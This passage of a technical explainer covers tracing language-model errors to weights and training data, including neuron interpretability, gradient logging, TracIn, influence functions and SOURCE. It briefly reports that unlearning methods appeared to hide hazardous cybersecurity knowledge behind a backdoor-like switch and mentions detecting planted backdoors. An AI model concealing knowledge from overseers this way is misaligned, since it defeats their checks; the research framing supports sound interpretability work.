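One case study by Bushnaq and colleagues comes about as close as anyone has to pinning a single answer to particular weights. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They followed gradients back from that word through the subcomponents and found two main routes. One detects femaleness at "princess" and carries it to the next position through attention in layer 3. The other detects the verb "lost" and raises the odds of a pronoun. Removing a single subcomponent in the layer 3 attention output changed the model's top prediction from "her" to "his".

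A few subcomponents can produce "her" in isolation without fully explaining how the full model produces it. Pruning the network to the smallest set that could do this left six subcomponents, and with only those six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. When an adversary could partly switch the others back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The full model also contains pathways that push toward other words, and something has to hold those back. A set chosen to survive the adversary had 150 subcomponents, and the adversary still lowered the probability to 0.443.

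The same analysis of "The prince lost his crown" suggests where some pronoun errors might come from. The six subcomponents that suffice for "his" are less specific to gender, and when Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model answered "his". The model seems to default to male pronouns unless something overrides them. If a model like this one wrote "his" about a princess, the cause could therefore be a missing or weak "female" signal, and a search for the weights that produce "his" would find weights that were working normally.

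Bushnaq and colleagues also rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emoticons. This is a proof of concept, and it is still unknown whether the method works on models as large as commercial ones.

### Are single neurons meaningful units?

If individual neurons had understandable functions, none of these methods would be necessary. A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP block. It computes an activation from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation, and adds the result back to the stream. Each neuron has its own weights, so tracing an error to a neuron would also identify the specific weights involved.

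For years, most interpretability researchers thought that individual neurons were the wrong units to study, because they had found neurons that respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The most famous, in an image model, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept across many neurons, with the concepts overlapping. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

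Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the early examples, now thinks he and others misread them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. What looks like an arbitrary mixture is often a neuron that started with one concept and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata attributes the messy late layers of the early image model to its architecture. With ordinary improvements to the design and no change in size or data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

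The 90% figure is rough because it comes from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata acknowledges, depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer measurements in the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which a judge model used to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

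Earlier studies mostly looked at the inputs that make a neuron fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap looked at what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

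In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that it takes no more neurons than autoencoder features to account for a model's behaviour, and that about a hundred neurons can control whether a verb agrees with its subject. If a neuron has more than one role, someone editing the model may not need to switch it off entirely. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider et al. (2026) intervened only when a neuron's activation fell in the range associated with one concept, and did substantially less damage to other concepts.

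Not everyone is persuaded. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still describes neurons as polysemantic, with each activation feeding several features. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, switching off weak neurons in each. When loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%, the share of neurons a model needed fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest has far more neurons, the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

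This count covers everything the model does at a token, so it overstates how many neurons any one fact needs. It still shows why the dispute matters less for tracing errors than it might seem. A neuron can have a single readable job while each fact depends on many neurons, as Shone and Dunlap report. Readable neurons make it much easier to understand how a wrong answer came about, but they don't let us pin the error on a single neuron. A neuron that helps to produce a wrong "John" usually also helps to produce the right "John" elsewhere.

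### What counts as proof of a location

Removing the suspected weights to see whether the error disappears can mislead in two ways. Removing something essential, such as a whole layer, will stop a wrong answer along with most right ones. Removing the weights that did cause the error may change nothing if the network has a backup pathway that gives the same answer, just as deleting one of the twenty copies of the shop's outdated help page left the chatbot's answer at 14 days. The remedy is to remove suspected weights in combination, but 150 subcomponents have about 10⁴⁵ possible combinations. An adversarial search like the one in VPD tries to find the informative combinations without testing them all.

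The complementary test, restoring, copies the activations that the suspected weights produce in one run into another run. If the wrong answer comes back, those activations are enough to cause it there. Yet the six subcomponents for "her" passed a version of this test and still left out most of the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues found the same problem in their study of closing brackets. After "<u,v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing certain attention subcomponents in layer 1 from the full model cut this to 0.015. In the pruned version, with everything else switched off, removing the same subcomponents left the probability at about 1, so that experiment alone would have suggested that layer 1 played no part in the answer.

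A claim that particular weights caused an error also has to be tested against chance. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns of the same problem in interpretability, where even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. An engineer who claims to have found the weights behind an error should therefore repeat the search on a randomly initialised network, and compare the effect of editing the identified weights with that of editing an equal number of others chosen at random.

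An edit provides the strongest evidence when its effects extend as far as the error did and no further. For the chatbot, a good edit to the suspected weights would change 14 to 30 in every phrasing, including "Can I still send this back after three weeks?", and would leave delivery times alone. Testing only the original question would miss both a narrow edit and a destructive one. (Gradient routing, a way of confining chosen data to chosen weights during training, would settle the location in advance.)

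Even an edit that passes such tests may leave the original weights in place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Those whose effect generalised seemed to work like a backdoor, a learned switch that changes the model's behaviour on certain kinds of input. Comparing the weights before and after such training would locate the switch but not the knowledge, which stayed where it was.

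## Can training keep a record of which example changed which weight?

Gradient descent changes weights by adding updates computed from training examples, so a training program could in principle log how much each example changed each weight. For a large model, the full log would be far too big to keep. Compressed logs are practical, at least for fine-tuning, but they don't preserve the changes to individual weights.

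### The complete record

Adding up all the updates of plain gradient descent gives:

w_T = w₀ − Σₜ (ηₜ/b) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ)

Here w₀ and w_T are the initial and final weights, b is the number of examples in a batch, and the inner sum runs over the examples in batch t. Each term comes from one example at one step, and together the terms account for the entire change in the weights.

In the three-example model, A added 0.5 to the weight, B added 0.25 and C added 1.625, for a total of 2.375. So the mislabelled example C supplied 68% of the final weight. (The record still credits an example with changes that later steps overwrote.)

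The record needs one entry per weight for every example. With a billion weights, a million examples and two bytes per entry, that comes to 2 petabytes, while the model itself takes 2 gigabytes. For the first training stage of the smaller Olmo 3 model, the record would take about 10 exabytes.

Two other methods can store the same information in less space. Saving the weights after every update would reduce storage to about 20 petabytes for that Olmo stage, because one copy covers all 512 sequences in the batch, but someone would then have to recompute the gradients. Saving the two factors of each gradient, the activations and the output gradients, saves space only for short texts. In a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, the factors take more space than the gradient once a text exceeds 1,024 tokens.

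### Shrinking the record with random projection

Most uses of the record don't need its individual entries. Checking whether a training example pushed the model toward a particular answer requires only the dot product of two gradients, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Random projection compresses each gradient while roughly preserving these dot products.

The program multiplies a gradient with p entries by a random matrix J with k rows, which leaves k numbers. In the version that *Traceprop* describes, each entry of J is +√(3/k) with probability 1/6, −√(3/k) with probability 1/6, and otherwise zero. The entries average zero and their squares average 1/k. If we expand the dot product of Ju and Jv for two gradients u and v, the terms that pair different entries of u and v therefore average zero, and the sum of the remaining terms averages u·v. The error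 of this compressed dot product shrinks as k grows.

For two unrelated gradients scaled to length 1, the typical error in their dot product is about 1/√k, or 0.016 when k is 4,096. With that k, the record for a million examples takes 8 gigabytes instead of 2 petabytes. *Traceprop* also derives a guarantee that covers every pair among 100,000 examples at once. It allows an error of up to 0.21 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, which the paper calls a 21% distortion. Because that limit is the same for every pair, the guarantee is of little use when the true dot product is small.

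The compressed record no longer shows which weight changed. In a billion-weight model, an estimate of a single weight's change from those 4,096 numbers would be off by about 500 times the size of a typical change. Projecting each layer separately at least keeps one layer's changes from being mixed with another's.

### TracIn

A large change to the weights may have nothing to do with the error under investigation. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed TracIn, a score that links weight changes to the error. In its ideal form, an example's score is the total fall in the loss on a test point over all the steps that used the example. If each step uses one example, the scores add up to the total fall in that loss during training. Loss Change Allocation similarly divides up the change in loss, but among weights instead of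 examples.

Real training uses mini-batches, and there is no obvious way to divide a batch's effect on the loss among its members. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use a first-order estimate, which assumes that the loss changes along a straight line during the step:

fall in test loss ≈ η ∇ℓ(test)·∇ℓ(example)

In a batch of b examples, each gets 1/b of this amount. An example's score is positive if its gradient points in a similar direction to the test point's.

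The estimate can be very inaccurate when steps are large. The table below applies the estimate to the three-example model, with a test point of x = 1 and y = 1.

| Step | Example | Test gradient before the step | Predicted fall in loss | Actual fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | B | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| 3 | C | −0.25 | 0.406 | −0.914 |

Before C's step the weight is 0.75, so raising it slightly would lower the loss. C's step raises the weight, so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.406. But the step takes the weight past the correct value of 1 to 2.375, and the loss rises by 0.914. TracIn would list the mislabelled example as helpful. The three predictions also add up to 1.031, although the loss started at 0.5 and could not fall by more than that.

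Real learning rates are usually much smaller. With small enough steps, C would score as helpful until the weight passed 1 and as harmful afterwards. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. However, they had lowered the learning rate and enlarged the batches because training sometimes failed to converge.

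Computing the score at every step would mean replaying the whole run. The practical version, TracInCP, uses a handful of saved checkpoints instead:

TracInCP = Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(wₖ, test)·∇ℓ(wₖ, example)

The sum runs over the checkpoints wₖ. The formula treats training as if it had visited every example once between consecutive checkpoints.

The choice of checkpoints can change whether an example looks harmful. If the three-example run had saved only its final weight, C would score −1.117 and the other two examples 0.945 each, so C would now look harmful. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly, since gradients late in training are small. For the digit network, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint.

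TracInCP can score an example that was never in the training data, as Pruthi and colleagues note, because it measures the effect the example would have had at those checkpoints. It is therefore also no longer strictly a record of training.

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether TracIn could find wrong labels. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and ranked the training examples by self-influence, the effect of an example on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for each of two rival methods.

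### Writing an answer as a sum over examples

TracIn scored C wrongly because the loss is a curved function of the weight. The one-weight model's output is a linear function of the weight, and for x = 1 it equals the weight. The output of 2.375 is therefore exactly the sum of 0.5 from A, 0.25 from B and 1.625 from C, which correctly shows that C pushed the output too high.

Pedro Domingos extended this kind of sum to deep networks in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). With N training examples, the output for a new input x is:

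f(x; w_T) = f(x; w₀) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ ℓ′ₙ(t) Kₜ(x, xₙ) dt

Here ℓ′ₙ(t) is the rate at which the loss on example n changes with the model's output for it. Kₜ(x, xₙ) is the dot product of the output's gradients for x and xₙ at time t, and its total over training is called the path kernel. An example contributes strongly if the model was getting it wrong when the example's gradient resembled that of x. The proof assumes a differentiable model, gradients over the full dataset, and infinitely small steps.

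Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately kernel machines, which store the training data and predict by measuring how similar a new input is to each stored example. One objection is that a kernel machine gives each example a fixed coefficient, but the coefficients in Domingos's result depend on the input. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) traces this to a step in the proof that multiplies and divides by the path kernel. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find such coefficients hard to interpret and prefer to stop at the sum above, which is all we need for tracing errors.

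The assumption of infinitely small steps is a bigger problem. Courtois and colleagues show that with ordinary steps the formula has an error that grows with the squares of the learning rates. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes this error by averaging the new input's gradient along the straight line between the weights before and after each step, while keeping the training gradients fixed. This is equivalent to applying integrated gradients to every update and dividing the result among the examples.

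In a test on handwritten digits, Bell and colleagues had to save the weights at every step and average over 200 points per step to match the network closely. Using one point, as earlier versions of the formula do, gave noticeably wrong predictions. They also require the untrained model to give the same output for every input. According to *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), the purpose of that condition is to let the sum reduce to a kernel machine, so tracing doesn't need it.

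Even when the examples' shares add up exactly to the total, other divisions are possible. Bell and colleagues point out that it is equally valid to follow a different path from the starting weights to the final ones, such as changing one weight at a time. The output stays the same, but the examples' shares can change, as the weights' shares did with integrated gradients. They also found that most contributions to a prediction reflected an overall change in the network's internal representation, so an example with a large share may have nothing specific to do with the answer.

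*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to mini-batches, momentum and Adam, the optimiser that AdamW is based on. The extended formula has an error proportional to the learning rate and excludes ReLU networks. It also gives the expected output over random choices of batches, which is of limited use to an engineer with one faulty model from one run.

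### Scoring examples by progress toward the final weights

It is also possible to score examples without choosing a test point. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measure how much closer an update brings the model to its final weights:

score of an update = ‖w_T − wₜ‖² − ‖w_T − wₜ₊₁‖²

The double bars denote the length of a vector. If a whole batch produces the update Δ, an example in it with update Δᵢ gets a share of 2Δᵢ·(w_T − wₜ) − Δᵢ·Δ. These shares add up to the batch's score.

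In the three-example model, A scores 2.125, B scores 0.875 and C scores 2.641. C scores highest because it brought the weight to its final value, which happens to be wrong. The method is therefore better suited to describing a training run than to finding the cause of an error.

Nishida and colleagues applied it to 18 training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models built for research on training. Each run had 154 checkpoints. Literary texts moved the weights toward their final values most strongly early in training, and scientific and technical texts did so later. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, the share of examples that moved the weights away from their final values stayed around 0–1% for most of the first half of training and reached 8–10% near the end.

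The checkpoint approximation works better late in training. Nishida and colleagues reran three short stretches of the smallest model's training and saved every step. The rank correlation between the approximate and exact scores was 0.59 in the early stretch, 0.81 in the middle one and 0.95 in the late one.

But distance between weights is an imperfect measure of learning, because very different weights can compute the same function, as in the two-weight network. When Nishida and colleagues instead used TracIn-style scores for particular subjects, they did not consistently find the shift from literature to science.

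### Traceprop: logging gradients as training runs

Most attribution tools reload the finished model and recompute every example's gradient. *Traceprop* avoids the extra pass by saving a compressed gradient during training, when the backward pass has already done most of the work:

1. In each linear layer it tracks, the logger captures the input activations aₜ and the output gradients gₜ for every example.
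2. It multiplies them by two small random matrices, Q and P, and stores the sum of (Pgₜ)(Qaₜ)ᵀ over token positions. With eight rows in each matrix, a layer's gradient becomes an 8 × 8 table, and the program never has to build the full gradient.
3. It also accumulates statistics on how the compressed activations and gradients vary. Some directions are common to most examples and inflate nearly every dot product, and these statistics make it possible to scale them down later.
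4. When someone asks about an output, the program compresses that output's gradient in the same way and ranks the training examples by their corrected dot products with it.

Traceprop added 2.6% to training time on Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights. LogIX, an existing tool that can also log during training, added 10.7% in its fastest configuration. On a model with 6.9 billion weights, Traceprop added 11.3% and LogIX added 27.0%. It is not known why Traceprop's overhead was higher on the larger model.

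These were short fine-tuning runs of 200 steps, with eight sequences of 128 tokens per step. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. So the results don't show how much overhead logging would add to a full pretraining run.

Accuracy is harder to measure. The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, predict each new model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. On a small transformer trained from scratch, Traceprop's method reached an LDS of 0.641, compared with 0.639 for LogIX and 0.001 for random scores. Without the correction in step 3, Traceprop's LDS was between 0.586 and 0.597.

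The 0.641 result, however, used gradients from the finished model rather than those logged during training. *Traceprop* compares the two directly in only one run, a fine-tune of GPT-2 on movie-review sentiment. The logged gradients had an LDS of 0.087 against 0.031 for the final ones, or 0.174 against 0.097 with a different estimator. Both gaps were within roughly one standard deviation, so logging during training probably does not reduce accuracy, but the evidence is thin.

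No method did well when the test moved to a pretrained model with 160 million weights. Traceprop scored 0.070 and LogIX 0.065, a difference within the noise. The scores were probably low because a pretrained model barely depends on any single fine-tuning example, which leaves little for any method to detect.

The logged gradients were also no better than simpler methods at finding planted faults. For wrong labels, the table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a method ranks a random mislabelled example above a random correctly labelled one.

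| Ranking method | AUC for wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Self-influence from raw dot products | 0.795 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.795 |
| Self-influence with a curvature correction | 0.781 |
| Loss | 0.705 |
| Random | 0.486 |

The first two rows match because a gradient's dot product with itself is its squared length, so both methods produce the same ranking. TracIn's self-influence is also a sum of squared gradient lengths, so it found wrong labels essentially by detecting unusually large gradients.

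For planted backdoors, comparing the model's internal activations worked better than any version of attribution. *Traceprop* gives no figures for that test because the run failed one of its checks, so this result is less certain.

### What complicates the record

The simple sum of gradients assumes plain gradient descent, but most large models train with AdamW, which uses a running average of gradients. A program could still log each example's share of that average. With the common setting of 0.9, a batch supplies 10% of the average at its own step, 9% at the next, 8.1% at the one after that, and so on.

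The adaptive step size is harder to handle, because each example also affects how far the others move the weights. Suppose the first batch contains A and C, whose gradients are −1 and −4 at the starting weight of 0. Adam's first step moves a weight by the learning rate η regardless of the gradient's size, so A's recorded share would be η/5. Without C in the batch, A would have moved the weight by the full η. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, adds a change that doesn't come from any example.

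Pruthi and colleagues note that TracIn's formula should change when training uses Adam. Nishida and colleagues use the plain gradient formula even though Pythia's optimiser was adaptive, and acknowledge that an exact account would be much more involved. (AdamW-influence, a method for estimating leave-one-out effects, is designed for this optimiser.)

Batch normalisation, which is common in image models, causes a different problem because it rescales each activation using the average and spread across the whole batch. Each example's loss then depends on the other examples, so the batch's gradient no longer divides cleanly into one part per example. *Traceprop* advises against using its per-example logging with such models. Transformers generally normalise within each example, so they avoid the problem.

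Even with a clean record, some weights carry more information about the data than others. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion and divided the trained weights into 128 groups. They calculated attribution scores from each group alone. Some groups had a fairly high LDS, while others contributed almost nothing.

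An ordinary dot product ignores these differences, so Li and colleagues gave each group a multiplier. With no correct answers to learn from, they adjusted the multipliers to make the top-ranked examples stand out more from the rest, so the result can inherit mistakes from the original ranking. The multipliers still improved the LDS for a small GPT-2 model, from 0.063 to 0.092 with a simplified TracIn and from 0.151 to 0.183 with EK-FAC, a method that corrects for curvature.

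Which weights are most useful to track also depends on what one wants to trace. In a test with generated pictures, Li and colleagues measured what share of the ten top-ranked training images had the same subject as the picture. Multipliers tuned for subjects raised that share from 19% to 51%, but lowered the share with a matching style from 62% to 31%. A logger that saves space by tracking only a few layers could therefore trace one aspect of an output well but miss the source of another.

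## How is the effect of leaving out an example estimated, and how accurate is the estimate?

In the three-example model, example A added 0.5 to the weight. If we skip A's step and run the other two, the final weight is 2.25 instead of 2.375, so A's leave-one-out effect is only 0.125. The later steps undid most of A's contribution. To estimate this effect without retraining, we have to work out how much of an example's change to the weights remains at the end of training. The best current methods do this almost perfectly for short or carefully controlled runs, but can do no better than chance for a long run from scratch.

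### How later steps shrink earlier changes

For x = 1, each training step replaces w with w − η(w − y), which equals (1 − η)w + ηy. Each step therefore multiplies whatever earlier steps added to w by 1 − η = 0.5. A added 0.5, and the steps on B and C each halve it, leaving 0.125. B added 0.25, which only the step on C halves, so B's effect is also 0.125. No step follows C, so its effect is the full 1.625 it added.

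In a deep network, a matrix takes the place of that factor. Suppose a small change δ enters the weights before step t. The gradient then changes by about Hₜδ, where Hₜ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on that step's batch. After the step, the change in the weights is (I − ηₜHₜ)δ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves δ as it is. Now leave an example with gradient g out of step s, in a batch of b examples. By the end of the last step, T, the weights have changed by about:

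Δw ≈ (ηₛ/b)(I − η_T H_T) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) g

For A this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.125, which is the correct value. The change in an output is the dot product of Δw with that output's gradient. If training uses an example several times, its effect is the sum over those uses. This calculation is called unrolled differentiation because it differentiates through every step of the training run.

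The formula is exact for the one-weight model, whose curvature is 1 everywhere. In a deep network, leaving out the example also changes the later Hessians, so the formula gives only a first-order estimate. How long a change to the weights lasts depends on the product of factors. A few steps usually erase a change in directions where the loss curves steeply upward, while a change in nearly flat directions persists. Where the loss curves downward, the factor exceeds 1 and the change grows.

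### Influence functions

Unrolling needs the weights from every step of training, but influence functions need only those from the end. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes them as estimating how an infinitesimal increase in one training point's importance affects the model. Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017.

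The derivation assumes that training reaches the single minimum w* of the average loss L over N examples. The gradient of L is zero there. If we multiply the loss ℓ of one example by 1 + ε, the minimum moves to the point where:

∇L(w) + (ε/N)∇ℓ(w) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H·dw/dε + (1/N)∇ℓ(w*) = 0. Solving for dw/dε and setting ε = −1, which removes the example, gives:

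Δw ≈ (1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓ(w*)

The dot product of the weight change with an output's gradient again gives the change in that output. The result resembles a TracIn score with the inverse Hessian between the two gradients, so that flat directions, in which the weights move most easily, count for more.

We can check the formula by training on the three examples to convergence. The weight settles at the average label, 2, where C's gradient is −2 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing C shifts the weight by −2/3. The true shift is −1, because the two remaining labels average 1. For removing either A or B, the formula predicts a shift of +1/3, and the true shift is +1/2.

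Every prediction is two thirds of the true value, so the ranking is right. The formula underestimates the shift because it uses the curvature of all three examples, although removing one also removes its share of the curvature. In this model, the true shift is the gradient divided by N − 1, while the formula divides by N. With a million examples, the difference would be negligible.

Stopping training early causes a worse problem because it can give the estimate the wrong sign. The original run stopped at 2.375 after one pass, and A's gradient at that weight is 1.375. The influence function predicts that removing A would raise the weight by 0.458, but skipping A's step lowered it by 0.125. The signs differ because A's step raised the weight during training, whereas a step on A from the final weight would lower it.

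### What influence functions measure in a deep network

Deep networks break both assumptions. Their minima are rarely unique, and developers usually stop training before it reaches one. The two-weight network from earlier fits its target of 1 with any pair of weights whose product is 1. The loss is flat along the curve these pairs form, so the Hessian has no inverse there. The common remedy is damping, which adds a small number λ to the diagonal of the Hessian. Barez and colleagues report that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

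Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch with retraining to five sources:

- Retraining starts from the initial weights, but an influence function describes a small move away from the final ones.
- Damping holds the new weights close to the old ones.
- If training stopped early, retraining lets the model improve on all the other examples too.
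- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Programs compute the inverse Hessian only approximately.

In most of their networks, each of the first three mattered at least ten times as much as the last two. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the final weights wₛ and looks for the weights w that minimise:

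(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(w, xᵢ), f(wₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/N)ℓ(w) + (λ/2)‖w − wₛ‖²

D measures how far the new prediction for training input xᵢ is from the old one, and for squared error it is half the squared difference. The PBRF describes how the finished model would change if it were made to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its weights about the same. Under that definition, the positive sign for A was correct, because a model at 2.375 must move up to increase its error on a label of 1.

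To test this, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks trained on handwritten digits. For each definition, the table gives the rank correlation between the change in test loss predicted by influence functions and the change under that definition.

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Training further from the final weights | PBRF |
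|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, correlations below about 0.45 could easily be chance, so the first column shows effectively no agreement. Influence functions did match retraining for logistic regression, which has a single minimum.

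Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. They also point out that when a model's training was stopped early, much of the change from retraining comes from the extra training rather than from the missing example. Both points are fair, but the PBRF is the wrong quantity for an engineer who wants to know whether deleting a page from the training data will fix the next version of a chatbot, because that depends on the effect of retraining.

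*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes that one should define the target separately from the method that approximates it. It also points out that a learner whose behaviour affects the data it receives, as in reinforcement learning, would have later seen different data if one example had been missing. The formulas above hold all the later batches fixed, so they leave out that part of the effect.

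### Approximating the inverse Hessian

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided building it by computing only its products with vectors, each of which takes roughly as long as a few backward passes. Repeating these multiplications gives closer and closer approximations to H⁻¹∇ℓ. The process has to start again for each new vector, though, which is slow when there are many outputs to explain.

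Later work mostly replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the weights. With the usual loss functions, this matrix never has negative curvature, so adding damping guarantees that it can be inverted, but it is still far too large to store.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes it manageable by treating each layer separately and using the outer-product form of its gradient, gaᵀ, where g holds the output gradients and a the input activations. The curvature between two weights is then an average of products of four numbers, two from g and two from a. EK-FAC starts by assuming that the two parts vary independently, so it can average the products within g and within a separately. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, this replaces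 a matrix of about 18 trillion entries with two of about 4 million each. The program then applies the inverse in four steps:

1. It finds the eigenvectors of the two small matrices, which are the directions in which activations and output gradients vary independently of each other.
2. It rewrites the example's gradient in terms of those directions.
3. It divides each entry by the curvature in its direction plus λ.
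4. It converts the result back to the original weights.

The "eigenvalue-corrected" part of the name refers to the third step, where EK-FAC measures the curvature for each pair of directions from the gradients instead of inferring it from the two small matrices. This corrects some of the error caused by the independence assumption, but EK-FAC still ignores any interaction between layers. In return, it works at a large scale, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies it to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

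### SOURCE: unrolling in segments

A better inverse doesn't help if training stopped early or ran in stages. When a developer pretrains a model on one dataset and fine-tunes it on another, influence functions have to treat the two as a single dataset and assume that the final weights are optimal for both. Unrolling handles stages without these assumptions, but by 2024 apparently no one had used exact unrolling on a network with more than 300,000 weights.

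SOURCE, a compromise from Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and the average Hessian as constant within each. The long product in the unrolled formula then reduces to a geometric series with a simple sum. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps multiplies the example's gradient by:

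(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

An influence function would use 1/σ. With η = 0.1 and K = 100, it agrees with SOURCE when σ = 1. When σ = 0.01, SOURCE gives 9.5 and the influence function gives 100, because the influence function assumes that training converged in a direction where the parameters had barely moved. Damping the influence function with λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1 reduces its value to 9.1. Damping can therefore be seen as a rough correction for the limited length of training, and SOURCE provides a formula for λ, which people otherwise tune by hand.

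SOURCE multiplies the result by e^(−ηKσ) for each later segment, using that segment's values, to account for what the segment erases. It gets the averages from saved checkpoints and the curvature from EK-FAC. With the six checkpoints that Bae and colleagues used, it takes about six times as much computation as an influence function.

SOURCE was tested on models with up to 120 million weights using the LDS, which compares a method's predictions with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. When each method computed its scores from a single training run, SOURCE beat TracIn, influence functions and TRAK, which compares randomly projected gradients. As theory suggests, its advantage was clearest in networks stopped after three passes through the data and networks trained in two stages. On the networks stopped early, influence functions did worse than TracIn.

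### Retraining noise

For every method Bae and colleagues tested, the correlation fell sharply when they removed a single example instead of a large subset. Retraining noise is part of the reason. Two models trained on the same data will differ if they start from different random weights or process the data in a different order, and the effect of one example is often much smaller than that difference.

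If removing an example changes an output by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs, we would need about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it for that change to be twice its standard error. If the effect were a hundredth of the standard deviation, we would need 80,000 of each. The usual leave-one-out "ground truth" is therefore mostly noise unless researchers average over many runs.

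The estimates are also noisy. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all give inconsistent scores when the training data is shuffled, and proposes a definition of influence based on a statistical test across runs. Bae and colleagues averaged over 5 to 100 retrained models for each of 100 subsets in their LDS measurements. Averaging each method's scores over ten trained models improved the results considerably, especially for TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE.

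Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimate the effect of leaving out an example by retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear function that predicts an output from which examples were present. Each example's coefficient is its score. For the three-example model trained to convergence, training on the pairs AB, AC and BC gives weights of 1, 2.5 and 2.5. Coefficients of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 2 for C fit all three results exactly, but they predict a weight of 3 for the full dataset, where the true value is 2. A datamodel fitted to subsets of one size can therefore be wrong about another. The number of models that must be trained is a larger obstacle to using the method.

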